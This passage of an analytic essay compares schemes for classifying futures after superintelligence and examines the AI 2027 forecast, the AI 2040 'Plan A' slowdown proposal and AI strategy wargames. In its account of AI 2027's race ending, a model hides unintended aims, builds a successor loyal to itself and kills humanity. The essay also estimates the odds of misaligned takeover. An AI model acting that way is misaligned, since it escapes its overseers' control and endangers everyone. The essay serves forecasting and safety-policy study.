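Suppose a superintelligence governs the Earth. Everyone knows it is in charge, and it enforces strict rules, but people are healthy, safe and mostly glad to have it. The table shows where this future fits in each scheme.

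| Scheme | Where this future belongs | Is it a success? |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Posthumanity, or a plateau if the AI keeps life much as it is now | Depends on what the AI prevents |
| Baum and colleagues | Technological transformation, and also astronomical if civilisation spreads into space | The class does not settle it |
| Dator | Transformation, or Discipline because of the strict rules | Neither good nor bad in itself |
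| Raskin and colleagues | No good fit | Probably not |
| Tegmark | Benevolent Dictator | Left to the reader |

Raskin and colleagues would probably object to how this world is governed. Its people may live well without damaging the environment, but Raskin expects a Great Transition to come from a movement of citizens, and here the citizens decide very little. The closest of his six scenarios may be Fortress World, because it is also authoritarian, although the people here are content.

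Bostrom could judge this world even more harshly. He defines an existential disaster as either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for desirable development. He could therefore put this world in the same category as extinction if the AI kept everyone comfortable but forbade all further progress. He might consider it a triumph if the AI allowed people to keep developing.

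More detail would settle some of this disagreement, such as whether citizens can dismiss the AI and whether they are allowed to leave. But two people who knew every fact about this world could still disagree about whether self-government is worth having when the ruler is kinder and wiser than any elected one. Planners can avoid confusion by recording what a future is like separately from how good they think it is.

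### What the lists leave out

None of these schemes places every possible future in exactly one class, as an ideal scheme would. A civilisation that is transformed by technology and then settles the galaxy belongs to two of Baum's classes. Tegmark's Descendants scenario is even harder to place in Bostrom's scheme. For Bostrom, a species can become extinct either by dying out with no meaningful continuation or by turning into something else, but his extinction scenarios cover only the first. AI that people regard as their children fits neither description well. Readers who care about human beings will call this outcome extinction, while those who care about intelligence may call it posthumanity.

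These schemes also have gaps. Dator deliberately set aside "flat" images of the future, in which little changes, so a plateau doesn't clearly fit any of his categories. Tegmark has no outcome in which several superintelligences fight each other, and none for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people lose influence without any AI seizing it. Except for Raskin and Swart's mixture, the schemes mostly describe the world as if everyone shared one fate, but half of humanity might live for a thousand years in space while the other half farmed much as it does today.

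The most serious gap is that Tegmark's list has no ordinary prosperous world in which AI stays useful but limited, either because progress stalled or because countries agreed to stop. Its futures without superintelligence include a police state, a return to pre-industrial life and extinction. His Egalitarian Utopia is more attractive and, in Conn's summary, has no superintelligence either. But it does have uploads, which are human minds copied onto computers, and the summary doesn't explain why such a society wouldn't go on to build superintelligence.

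Vinge allowed that progress might stall. He thought people would probably see the result as a golden age, though it would be the end of progress. If the list of scenarios left out a future in which progress stalls, a government considering a treaty to restrict AI could compare superintelligence only with tyranny, poverty or death. Planners would also be treating superintelligence as certain to arrive, like the monsoon flood in Wack's example, when whether it will arrive is one of the questions they need to examine.

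Vinge doubted that people could choose this future. He argued that every advance in automation gives such an advantage in business and war that banning one merely ensures that someone else gets it first. Competition between countries and companies in 2026 makes this a serious objection to any permanent ban. But a treaty that held for only a century would still shape several generations' lives, so this future belongs on the list even if Vinge is right in the end.

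### Comfortable futures that fall far short

A list that runs from extinction to utopia can also hide large differences among the good futures. *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, examines them. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people who are free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. They argue that this world might still achieve only a small part of what was possible.

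Humanity's long-run future could fall short in ways that its inhabitants never notice. They might own digital minds that can suffer, and treat them as software. They might stay in one solar system even though billions of galaxies are within reach. They might fill their world with blissful but passive beings. That would be excellent if only pleasant experience matters, but a terrible waste if friendship and achievement matter too. Many past societies accepted slavery without seeing it as a catastrophe, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

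One flaw can greatly reduce a future's value if the things that make a future good multiply instead of adding up. Suppose a future scores 0.9 out of 1 for happiness, freedom, diversity and fairness, but 0.1 for its treatment of digital minds. Its average score is 0.74, but the product of the five scores is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such a future to a person whose life goes well in every way except for severe chronic pain. The comparison is plausible for one life, but it may not apply to a whole civilisation, because a flaw in one place need not spoil what happens elsewhere.

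MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, uses rough numbers to show what is at stake. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best that people could feasibly achieve. Then:

- Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of the best feasible value.
- Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk to survival, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

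By MacAskill's estimate, improving the futures in which people survive has 36 times as much room for gain as raising the chance of survival. The two would have equal room if survival had a 50% chance and the typical surviving future were 50% as good as possible, so the result depends on his pessimism about what people will do with a long future. He also thinks it is probably harder to improve good futures than to prevent catastrophes, and he concludes only that the two kinds of work have roughly similar priority.

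Moorhouse and MacAskill define the percentages in terms of gambles, so if common-sense utopia is worth less than half as much as the best feasible future, a coin toss between that future and extinction is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would presumably refuse the coin toss, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view is not intuitively obvious.

Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it is hard to work out a moral theory that supports refusing the coin toss. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, a perfect society across the whole Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what is possible. A theory can cap value, but if the cap applies to the entire universe, humanity's share is so small that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. Refusing makes sense if the cap applies only to the difference that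 humanity makes, and if the theory subtracts bad things from good ones before applying the cap. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that theory implausible, but someone could reasonably be more confident that the coin toss is a mistake than in any of these theories.

Readers who reject the percentages can still use MacAskill's idea of "viatopia", a state from which society can steer itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. In a viatopia, the risk of catastrophe would probably be very low, people with different moral views could flourish, and many futures would still be open. Planners can use it to judge the benevolent AI scenario without first agreeing on an ideal society. That world may be a viatopia if its citizens can change its rules as they learn more, but otherwise it is a final destination, and any mistakes in its rules would be permanent.

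### Whether anything can be foreseen

These lists would be pointless if nobody could know anything about the world after superintelligence. Vinge called its arrival a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and wrote that science-fiction authors already felt an opaque wall across the future. Others have compared this point to the edge of a black hole, beyond which no observer can see. *Event Horizon Thesis*, a LessWrong wiki entry edited by steven0461, supports this view with the argument that anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would also be a superintelligence.

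The argument is sound, but it only shows that people cannot predict a superintelligence's every action. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win but not the grandmaster's moves, because a beginner who could predict the moves would play just as well. Similarly, people who knew a superintelligence's goal might have a good idea of where it would end up, even if they could not guess how it would get there.

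Vinge's position was milder than his most famous phrases. In 1998 Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did so and Vinge replied, Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson writes in *Singularity* (1998) that Vinge mostly satisfied him that "unknowable" was not meant literally, and offered "qualitatively less understandable" instead. Vinge's original essay also contains predictions about the world after the singularity, for example that it would still have plenty of jobs for machines of roughly human intelligence.

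He also distinguished a mind that is only faster from one that is different in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. A fast but human-like mind would be fairly easy to reason about, since economists and psychologists already study human minds. The objection is strongest for minds that differ from people as much as people differ from dogs.

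Physical limits would apply to those minds too. No known physical process can carry a message faster than light, so a ruler on Earth would wait more than eight years for a reply from the nearest star beyond the Sun and could not govern a galaxy day by day. Engineers can also work out what some machines could do long before anyone can build them, which Bostrom considers the best available way to judge future technology. But these limits still allow an enormous range of possible futures. The Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, and a civilisation could use that energy to support happy lives, use it to run prisons, or leave it unused.

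Competition further narrows the range of possible futures. If two groups start with equal resources, and one expands them by 2% a year and the other by 1%, the faster group will have about 19,000 times as much after a thousand years. Unless something stops the faster group, the future will mostly reflect its habits, however intelligent both groups are. A single world government, run by people or an AI, could stop it, so this prediction applies only to futures where no single actor has won.

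Selection limits which arrangements could survive for a very long time, because whatever fails to maintain or copy itself eventually disappears. Bostrom notes that if present social and economic conditions somehow stayed fixed, evolution would favor people inclined to have large families until population growth used up the available resources, as Thomas Malthus predicted. Recurrent collapse is also unlikely to continue indefinitely, since any cycle might be the last. The arrangements that survive may not be good for the people living under them, because a cruel regime can maintain itself as well as a kind one.

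Together, these replies refute the claim that nothing beyond the transition can be foreseen. They rule out some futures, such as endless exponential growth, and make others unlikely, such as a plateau that nobody enforces. They also support conditional predictions, for example that lasting competition would favour groups that expand. They do not show whether competition will last, or what a superintelligence that ended it would want. Those two unknowns largely determine whether the future looks more like Benevolent Dictator or Conquerors, and Vinge's warning still largely applies to that question.

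## One future in detail: narrative forecasts and plans worked back from a goal

Someone who knew that the future would look like Tegmark's Conquerors still would not know what to expect next year, or when people could have prevented it. A narrative forecast addresses such questions by following one path closely. Its writers start from the present, decide what is most likely to happen in the next few months, and write it down with dates and numbers. They then treat those events as settled, work out what would follow, and repeat this for each period until the story ends. Kahn also wrote step-by-step stories, but did not offer them as his best guess about the future.

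### From "What 2026 Looks Like" to AI 2027

The best-known narrative forecast about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of Daniel Kokotajlo's August 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", which told the story of AI year by year. More than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted that models would reason in written steps before answering, that the United States would impose sweeping export controls on AI chips, and that single training runs would cost $100 million. He also got many things wrong. According to Second Thoughts, an *AI 2027* co-author has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than feared.

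OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he left in 2024 and founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel he had promised. His record is good evidence of skill, but readers picked out his post from many others partly because it had turned out well.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then discarded the draft and started over. The first ending was a disaster, so they wrote a second branch from roughly the same premises to show a more hopeful outcome. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

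| Date in the story | Main events |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear. They are unreliable, but programmers find them useful |
| Late 2025 | OpenBrain, a fictional American company, trains Agent-1, which is especially good at AI research |
| 2026 | AI speeds up OpenBrain's research by about half, and China combines its AI companies' efforts |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 programs better than any person |
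| September 2027 | Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher, but has aims its makers did not intend |
| October 2027 | The public learns of this, and a committee from the company and the government must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 |

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and the resulting superintelligence eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, discovers what it has been doing and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can read. Those models lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Pethokoukis (2026) notes in *Superintelligence soon* that this ending brings astonishing prosperity, but that the committee could use loyal AI to lock in its power permanently.

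### The most likely year and the middle year

The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of having arrived, were later. Many readers took the title to mean that they expected AGI in 2027. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives Kokotajlo's median as 2028 and the other authors' as ranging from 2031 to 2035. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, thought AI would take about three times as long to outperform the best programmers as the other forecasters expected.

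The mode and the median differ because the probabilities have a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. The mode is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30%, and the median is 2029.

Writing a story one period at a time can also make its events happen too soon. Suppose the story has five steps, and each most often takes six months but averages ten because it occasionally runs very late. A writer who picks the most likely duration for each step gets a total of 30 months, but the average total is 50.

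### How the predictions have scored

In early 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own 2025 predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that the measurable ones were coming true at roughly 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the others were on schedule.

| Prediction | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
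| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Front-runner's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

In the story, AI begins its rapid rise at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress takes about 32 months, which moves the start of the rise to late 2027 and superintelligence to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

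The 65% figure depends on how the authors averaged the predictions. The fifteen individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead. Second Thoughts raises a more important problem. The story depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the authors estimate that this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. An outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), had put progress only about a month behind the story, but it covered just the first few months, when predictions are easiest.

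The wrong forecast of the front-runner's lead also affects the plot. OpenBrain's committee can slow down without losing the lead because its company is months ahead. If several companies are level, one that pauses falls behind.

By November 2026 the assessment had changed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given an effect this large less than a 4% chance.

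METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the bottom of that range AI's contribution would be only about 1.2-fold. The estimate also covers only one company. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the view, common a year earlier, that the story's timeline was far too fast.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The authors supported the date of 2027 partly with a statistical model, and in June 2025 titotal, a physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of it. The model extended METR's time horizons into the future. In one version, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take

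4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

so AI can do tasks of unlimited length in under four years, wherever it starts. From a horizon of 15 minutes, this curve needs about 28 months to reach one working month. From 15 seconds, a horizon sixty times shorter, it needs only about 36.

Titotal objected that the authors gave little reason to expect such a curve, that it fitted past data badly, and that a graph the team had shared did not match the model. The authors admitted errors and revised the model, but kept the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. They argued that an AI that can manage a one-month project needs few new skills to manage a two-month one. That is plausible, but it does not show that each doubling should take 10% less time rather than 3%.

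The error in the graph changed the forecast's grade. According to AI Futures Project, time horizons had grown at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the model. Some defenders replied that the team had reached its dates by other means and used the curve only as a check. If so, the mistake had little effect on the dates, but readers had the wrong idea of how the team reached them.

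By August 2026 the team had accepted part of the criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what horizon would let AI replace programmers and because small disagreements about acceleration produce very different dates. They added estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

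### Dates that moved both ways

In late 2025 the team moved its dates back. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing *The Guardian*, reported that the new forecast put autonomous programming in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management expert, who thought people were beginning to realise how much the inertia of the real world would delay change. The team then moved its dates earlier again.

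| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, Kokotajlo's median | 2028 |
| Late 2025 | Superintelligence, the team's model | 2034 |
| Early 2026 | AI replaces programmers, Kokotajlo's median | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI replaces programmers, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI replaces AI researchers, Kokotajlo's median | Around the end of 2028 |
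| November 2026 | AI replaces AI researchers, all the authors | Probably 2027 |

The rows cover different milestones, so they do not form a single series. Here, AI "replaces" researchers only when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI.

The April change shows how much these dates depend on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports new data and a faster trend, but also that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because a new model had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

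Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the November update goes slightly too far. He puts the chance that AI replaces researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the baseline. The team's willingness to publish its changes is a strength, but its dates have moved by several years within one year, which makes them a poor basis for any plan that works only if they are right.

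### Ten steps at 80% each

Like GO-Science's Take-Off scenario, a detailed story is unlikely to come true in every part. Suppose it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance of all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. A reader who found every step convincing might give the whole story far better odds than that.

Defenders reply that the steps are not independent. If AI progress is fast enough to automate programming in March, it is more likely to automate research by September. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the writers have understood the situation well, in which case each step has a 96% chance, and a 40% chance that they have not, in which case each has 56%. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, since 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.56 = 0.8. But the chance of all ten is now

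0.6 × 0.96¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

This is nearly four times as high. The reply works only if 80% is the chance of each step considered on its own. People reading a story naturally take it as the chance of a step once all the earlier ones have happened. In that case, the 80% already accounts for the correlation, and 11% is the right answer.

*AI 2027* has far more than ten details, so the chance that its exact story happens is close to zero on any assumption, but most of the details do not matter to its main claim. China could steal a different model in a different month, or no model at all, and AI could still take over AI research and escape control. It is therefore more useful to ask which steps an ending needs. The race ending's steps include AI that speeds up its own improvement, AI aims that its makers fail to detect, and people who carry on regardless. Three steps that each have an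 80% chance have a 51% chance of all happening, even if they are independent.

The other defence, made by Kokotajlo and colleagues, is that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. "AI will soon get much better at programming" would have passed any test in 2025. The prediction that models would score 85% on SWE-bench was clearly wrong, because they started at 72% and gained only a fifth of the predicted thirteen points. But being easy to check does not make a story more probable, and its vividness may lead readers to think it more likely than it is.

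### Choosing the ending first

*AI 2027* was written as a prediction, not a recommendation, and the committee in its better ending changes course only at the last moment. A planner who wants to know how to reach a good outcome can instead start from that outcome and reason backwards.

The Canadian energy researcher John Robinson named this "backcasting" in 1982. He thought long-range energy forecasts were misleading because future demand depended largely on policies governments had yet to choose. In his version, the analyst sets out the goals and limits, describes the present system, and lists the outside factors that policy cannot control, then builds a path between the present and the goal and examines its social, economic and environmental effects. Robinson wanted to know whether a future was feasible and what it would cost, not how likely it was.

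For example, a country might want to stop adding carbon dioxide to the air by 2050. If its cars last about 15 years, it has to stop selling petrol cars by about 2035. Before then it needs enough chargers, so it has to start expanding its electricity grid now. Working backwards from a distant goal gives today's government a deadline to meet.

### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published a plan of this kind called *AI 2040*. It recommends "Plan A", in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 without the plan. The text runs forwards, year by year. The authors recommend adopting the plan, though they don't expect this to happen, and they predict what would follow if it did.

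They chose a story because they think most AI policies fail "scenario scrutiny". Someone who tries to write a plausible account of a policy succeeding often finds that the policy would work less well than it seemed or have worse side effects. The table shows the main steps, as Hamamoto summarises them, and what each makes possible.

| Year | Step | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the American presidential election | A president can propose drastic measures |
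| 2029 | The United States and China agree to stop racing, declare their chips and pause all new training | Each side can check the other before research restarts |
| 2030 | Research restarts, with almost all of it public | Outsiders can spot unsafe methods, and dozens of companies catch up |
| 2035 | AI matches top human experts in every field, and countries stop making it more capable | Researchers have time to study AI that people can still control |
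| 2038–39 | Alignment becomes a mature science | Regulators have evidence on which AI to trust |
| 2040 | Regulators loosen the limits | Careful development of superintelligence can begin |

The plan does not require the two countries to trust each other. AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories make and which are hard to hide in a data centre. Inspectors from each side would therefore check the other's chips, and devices in the data centres would confirm that the chips were running existing models, not training new ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, gives the team's estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips.

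The plan is also meant to ensure that each side loses its computing power if the agreement fails. China would build new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build new ones in Mongolia. If either country broke the deal, the other could seize or destroy its rival's nearby data centres with few deaths. The plan's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

Going more slowly is not necessarily safer. Alexander points out that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Going slowly would also give a hidden project more time to succeed, and better chips would eventually let small groups train dangerous AI. The plan therefore has to achieve its purpose within a decade or two.

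### What the plan depends on

Plan A has to slow anyone who breaks the deal more than it slows those who comply. In a discussion prompted by Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a member of the Plan A team estimated a roughly 10% chance that a secret project would build AI matching top experts before 2040 without being detected. Such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal.

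That estimate relies on a number that *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) lists as needing more research. The team's best guess is that an intelligence explosion with a tenth of the computing power would be six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds at a thirtieth of the computing power, the explosion would be about 14 times slower (6^1.48). An explosion that would normally take one year would then take 14, so a secret project that began in 2029 would finish after the plan did. If the factor for a tenth of the computing power were 3.5 instead of 6, the explosion would take a little more than six years and finish around 2035, just as everyone else paused. The plan's safety therefore depends heavily on how far ideas can substitute for chips, which research on self-improving AI has not settled.

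The agreement also has to last, and the same team member put the chance that it collapses or seriously weakens by 2040 at about 50%. If that risk is independent of the 10% risk from a secret project, the plan has about a 45% chance of avoiding both (0.5 × 0.9). The plan also depends on alignment being solvable within those years, but hard enough to justify the delay.

### The alternatives its authors compare

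The scenario branches in 2029 and includes a sketch of what would happen if the United States chose differently. The estimates below are Eli Lifland's medians, except in the last column, which gives the range across five authors. "Takeover" means that misaligned AI takes control.

| Plan | Time from automated programming to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
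|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and use the lead for safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic rules | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows down by itself | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

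Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C and D. The authors' separate estimates support this ranking. They disagree widely about racing, putting the chance of avoiding a takeover anywhere from 10% to 55%, but they all put it between 70% and 81% under Plan A. They all helped write the plan, though, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among outsiders would be.

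Lifland estimates that Plan A would avoid a takeover in 72% of cases but lead to a great future in only 42%. The 30-point difference covers cases where people keep control of AI but the outcome still disappoints, for example because a small group holds too much power. Multiplying 42% by the 3–15% chance of adoption gives a roughly 1–6% chance that the world both follows Plan A and reaches a great future.

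Plan S, an indefinite halt to more capable AI, does not appear in Lifland's table. In a debate about AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo said Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The team prefers Plan A because it expects either agreement to break down eventually. If a halt collapsed after ten years, researchers would return to the race having learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would not have had more advanced models to study. Someone who thinks a treaty could last fifty years has good reason to prefer Plan S.

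### Objections to Plan A

Many critics doubt that superintelligence is coming by 2040. Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doubts it should oppose the plan, because controls on chips and research have real drawbacks. The writer Ramez Naam regards those controls as authoritarian. One reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more about a world in which self-improvement stalls. If it did stall, the plan would impose ten years of inspections to prevent something that was not going to happen. Its supporters could answer that governments can lift the restrictions, but agencies and treaties often outlast their purpose.

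The economic forecasts are easier to criticize. The scenario has the American economy growing by about 50% in 2032 alone. Some of the plan doesn't depend on that growth, since inspectors could count chips just as well if the economy grew by 3%. Pethokoukis therefore goes too far when he argues that if one key premise is absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. But without a boom, the government could not afford the payments meant to make up for lost jobs. Every American adult would receive $45,000 in 2032, for a total of about $12 trillion, or roughly 40% of what the country produced in 2025.

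Tom Davidson objects that the plan piles up "dry tinder", because companies would keep building data centres while rules limited how they used them. If the agreement collapsed, they could turn all that computing power to AI research and set off a faster intelligence explosion than the one the plan was meant to prevent. The arrangement in Canada and Mongolia is supposed to stop this by destroying the chips, but leaders would have to act within days during a crisis. Larsen would like a version that limits the number of chips instead, and notes that it would be easier to enforce.

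Publishing almost all research creates another difficulty. Critics in the debate with Kokotajlo fear that somebody will discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, after which counting chips would no longer help. The two governments could keep such research secret, but each would then know the method and could use it without the other finding out. Publication also conflicts with Plan A's principle of reversibility, because nobody can take back a published algorithm. Plan A aims to reduce the danger by steering companies towards progress that needs very large computers.

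Some critics doubt, on political grounds, that anyone would sign the deal. In the reactions that Mowshowitz collected, some expect China to refuse any deal that leaves it behind and the United States to refuse any that does not leave it ahead. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. One commenter on the announcement in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) asks why a president who feared superintelligence would leave it in private hands. Plan B puts the laboratories under the president, but Plan A keeps many competing companies.

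Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, calls it "selective optimism". The American government behaves wisely because the authors chose to write it that way, while China is supposed to behave realistically. Readers can't easily tell which events the authors recommend, which they predict, and which they included to keep the story believable.

### A path and the will to take it

A plan like this can show that a path is coherent. If it covers every year from 2029 to 2040 without contradiction, and critics can't find an impossible step, then nobody can dismiss a slowdown just for lack of an explanation of how it would work. Critics can also attack particular parts, as Davidson did with the spare computing power, and suggest repairs, which they could not do with a general call for international cooperation.

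The plan cannot show that leaders will follow it, because a coherent story requires only that they could make each choice. Its authors think a race is the most likely outcome. According to the Croatian news site tportal, Kokotajlo responds that an American president will one day panic about AI, and that he wants ideas like Plan A to be part of public debate by then. Governments have adopted once unthinkable measures in earlier crises, including the lockdowns of 2020.

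The timing may be the most urgent problem. Lifland and colleagues begin Plan A with an agreement in 2029, but they now expect AI to replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies slow down. If they are right, that agreement would come about two years too late. They therefore call for an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. Rival companies would have to stop before any inspectors could check that they had.

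## Rehearsing the transition in games

In a scenario game, players make the decisions that a written scenario fixes in advance. In Plan A, for example, the American president signs a treaty with China in 2029, but in a game the person playing the president could refuse. Each player takes a role, such as China's defence minister or the head of an AI company, and pursues that person's aims. A facilitator then works out the combined result of their decisions. The tabletop exercises that informed *AI 2027* were games of this kind.

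### How a game works

Suppose a foreign ministry wants to test a treaty that limits how many AI chips each country may own. It might divide twelve people into teams for two governments and two companies, and tell only the Chinese team about a hidden data centre. The teams negotiate, then write down their public and secret actions. The facilitator decides the results, announces the ones everyone would notice, and tells each team privately what only it would know.

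After several turns, each covering a year or two, the facilitator reveals the secrets. The players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's rulings they thought were wrong, while somebody takes notes. Facilitators can base these rulings on their own knowledge, dice rolls, or a table that compares the resources behind each action. A tabletop exercise usually lasts a few hours. Large military games often have separate umpires and can take a year to plan.

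The treaty's author may have assumed that China would declare all its chips. In the game, the Chinese team might not declare the data centre, and the Americans might find out and start a secret project of their own. A written scenario could include these events only if its author had thought of them.

Some evidence suggests that role play helps people predict conflicts. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people tried to forecast the decisions of parties in a conflict. Experts and novices both did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people took the opposing roles and dealt with each other, their group decisions matched the real ones much more closely. The researchers could measure this because they knew how the conflicts had turned out, but nobody can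 yet score a game about AGI in the same way.

### Intelligence Rising

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) reviews the ways people imagine the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys, and finds too few realistic role-plays. Researchers in Oxford and Cambridge had been improvising such games since 2017. In one, three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. When the game ended, in a fictional 2035, unemployment was 17.1%, there was a universal basic income, and China planned to build a small city on Mars. AGI existed, but sources' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

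Every improvised game was different, which made it hard to find patterns, so in 2019 the researchers created Intelligence Rising, which has fixed rules. Four teams, usually of two or three people each, play the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). Each turn represents about two years. A team can take two policy actions of any kind, from taxing a company to blockading Taiwan. It also assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done.

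The most advanced technology in the game's technology tree is AI that could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe, and earlier safety research improves the odds. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but the game can also end with every team losing.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play in total. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. Governments and companies hacked their rivals to steal AI secrets, and a theft on the last turn could bring a trailing team level with the leader. In quite a few games, a bloc that was about to lose the race attacked the one in front. In about a third of the more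 recent games, competition for chips was China's main reason for moving against Taiwan. These moves slowed AI progress but didn't stop it.

In the games, governments usually dealt with problems only after they appeared. Some were still working on disinformation and data rules while companies were automating jobs on a large scale or building the most advanced AI. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop that AI jointly, but someone often broke the agreement.

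No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI over safety worries, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams paused earlier, before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often ended better. Games had the best chance of ending well when players built trust over several turns and then made an agreement with strict inspections. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to think that such an agreement should guarantee the independence of whichever states lose the race, because a state that expects to lose its independence has a reason to attack first.

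### RAND's Infinite Potential

RAND's games are more like emergency meetings than contests. Ten to 16 people typically spend two hours on a crisis, without preparing beforehand. An expert briefs them, they argue about what to do, and a second briefing then changes the crisis, usually for the worse. Girven, writing for the RAND team in October 2025, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has since put the total in the hundreds.

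*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these games in detail. The players are senior American officials who must advise the president, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. A cyberattack on robots, drones, self-driving vehicles, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players must still recommend a response, and their preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

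| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
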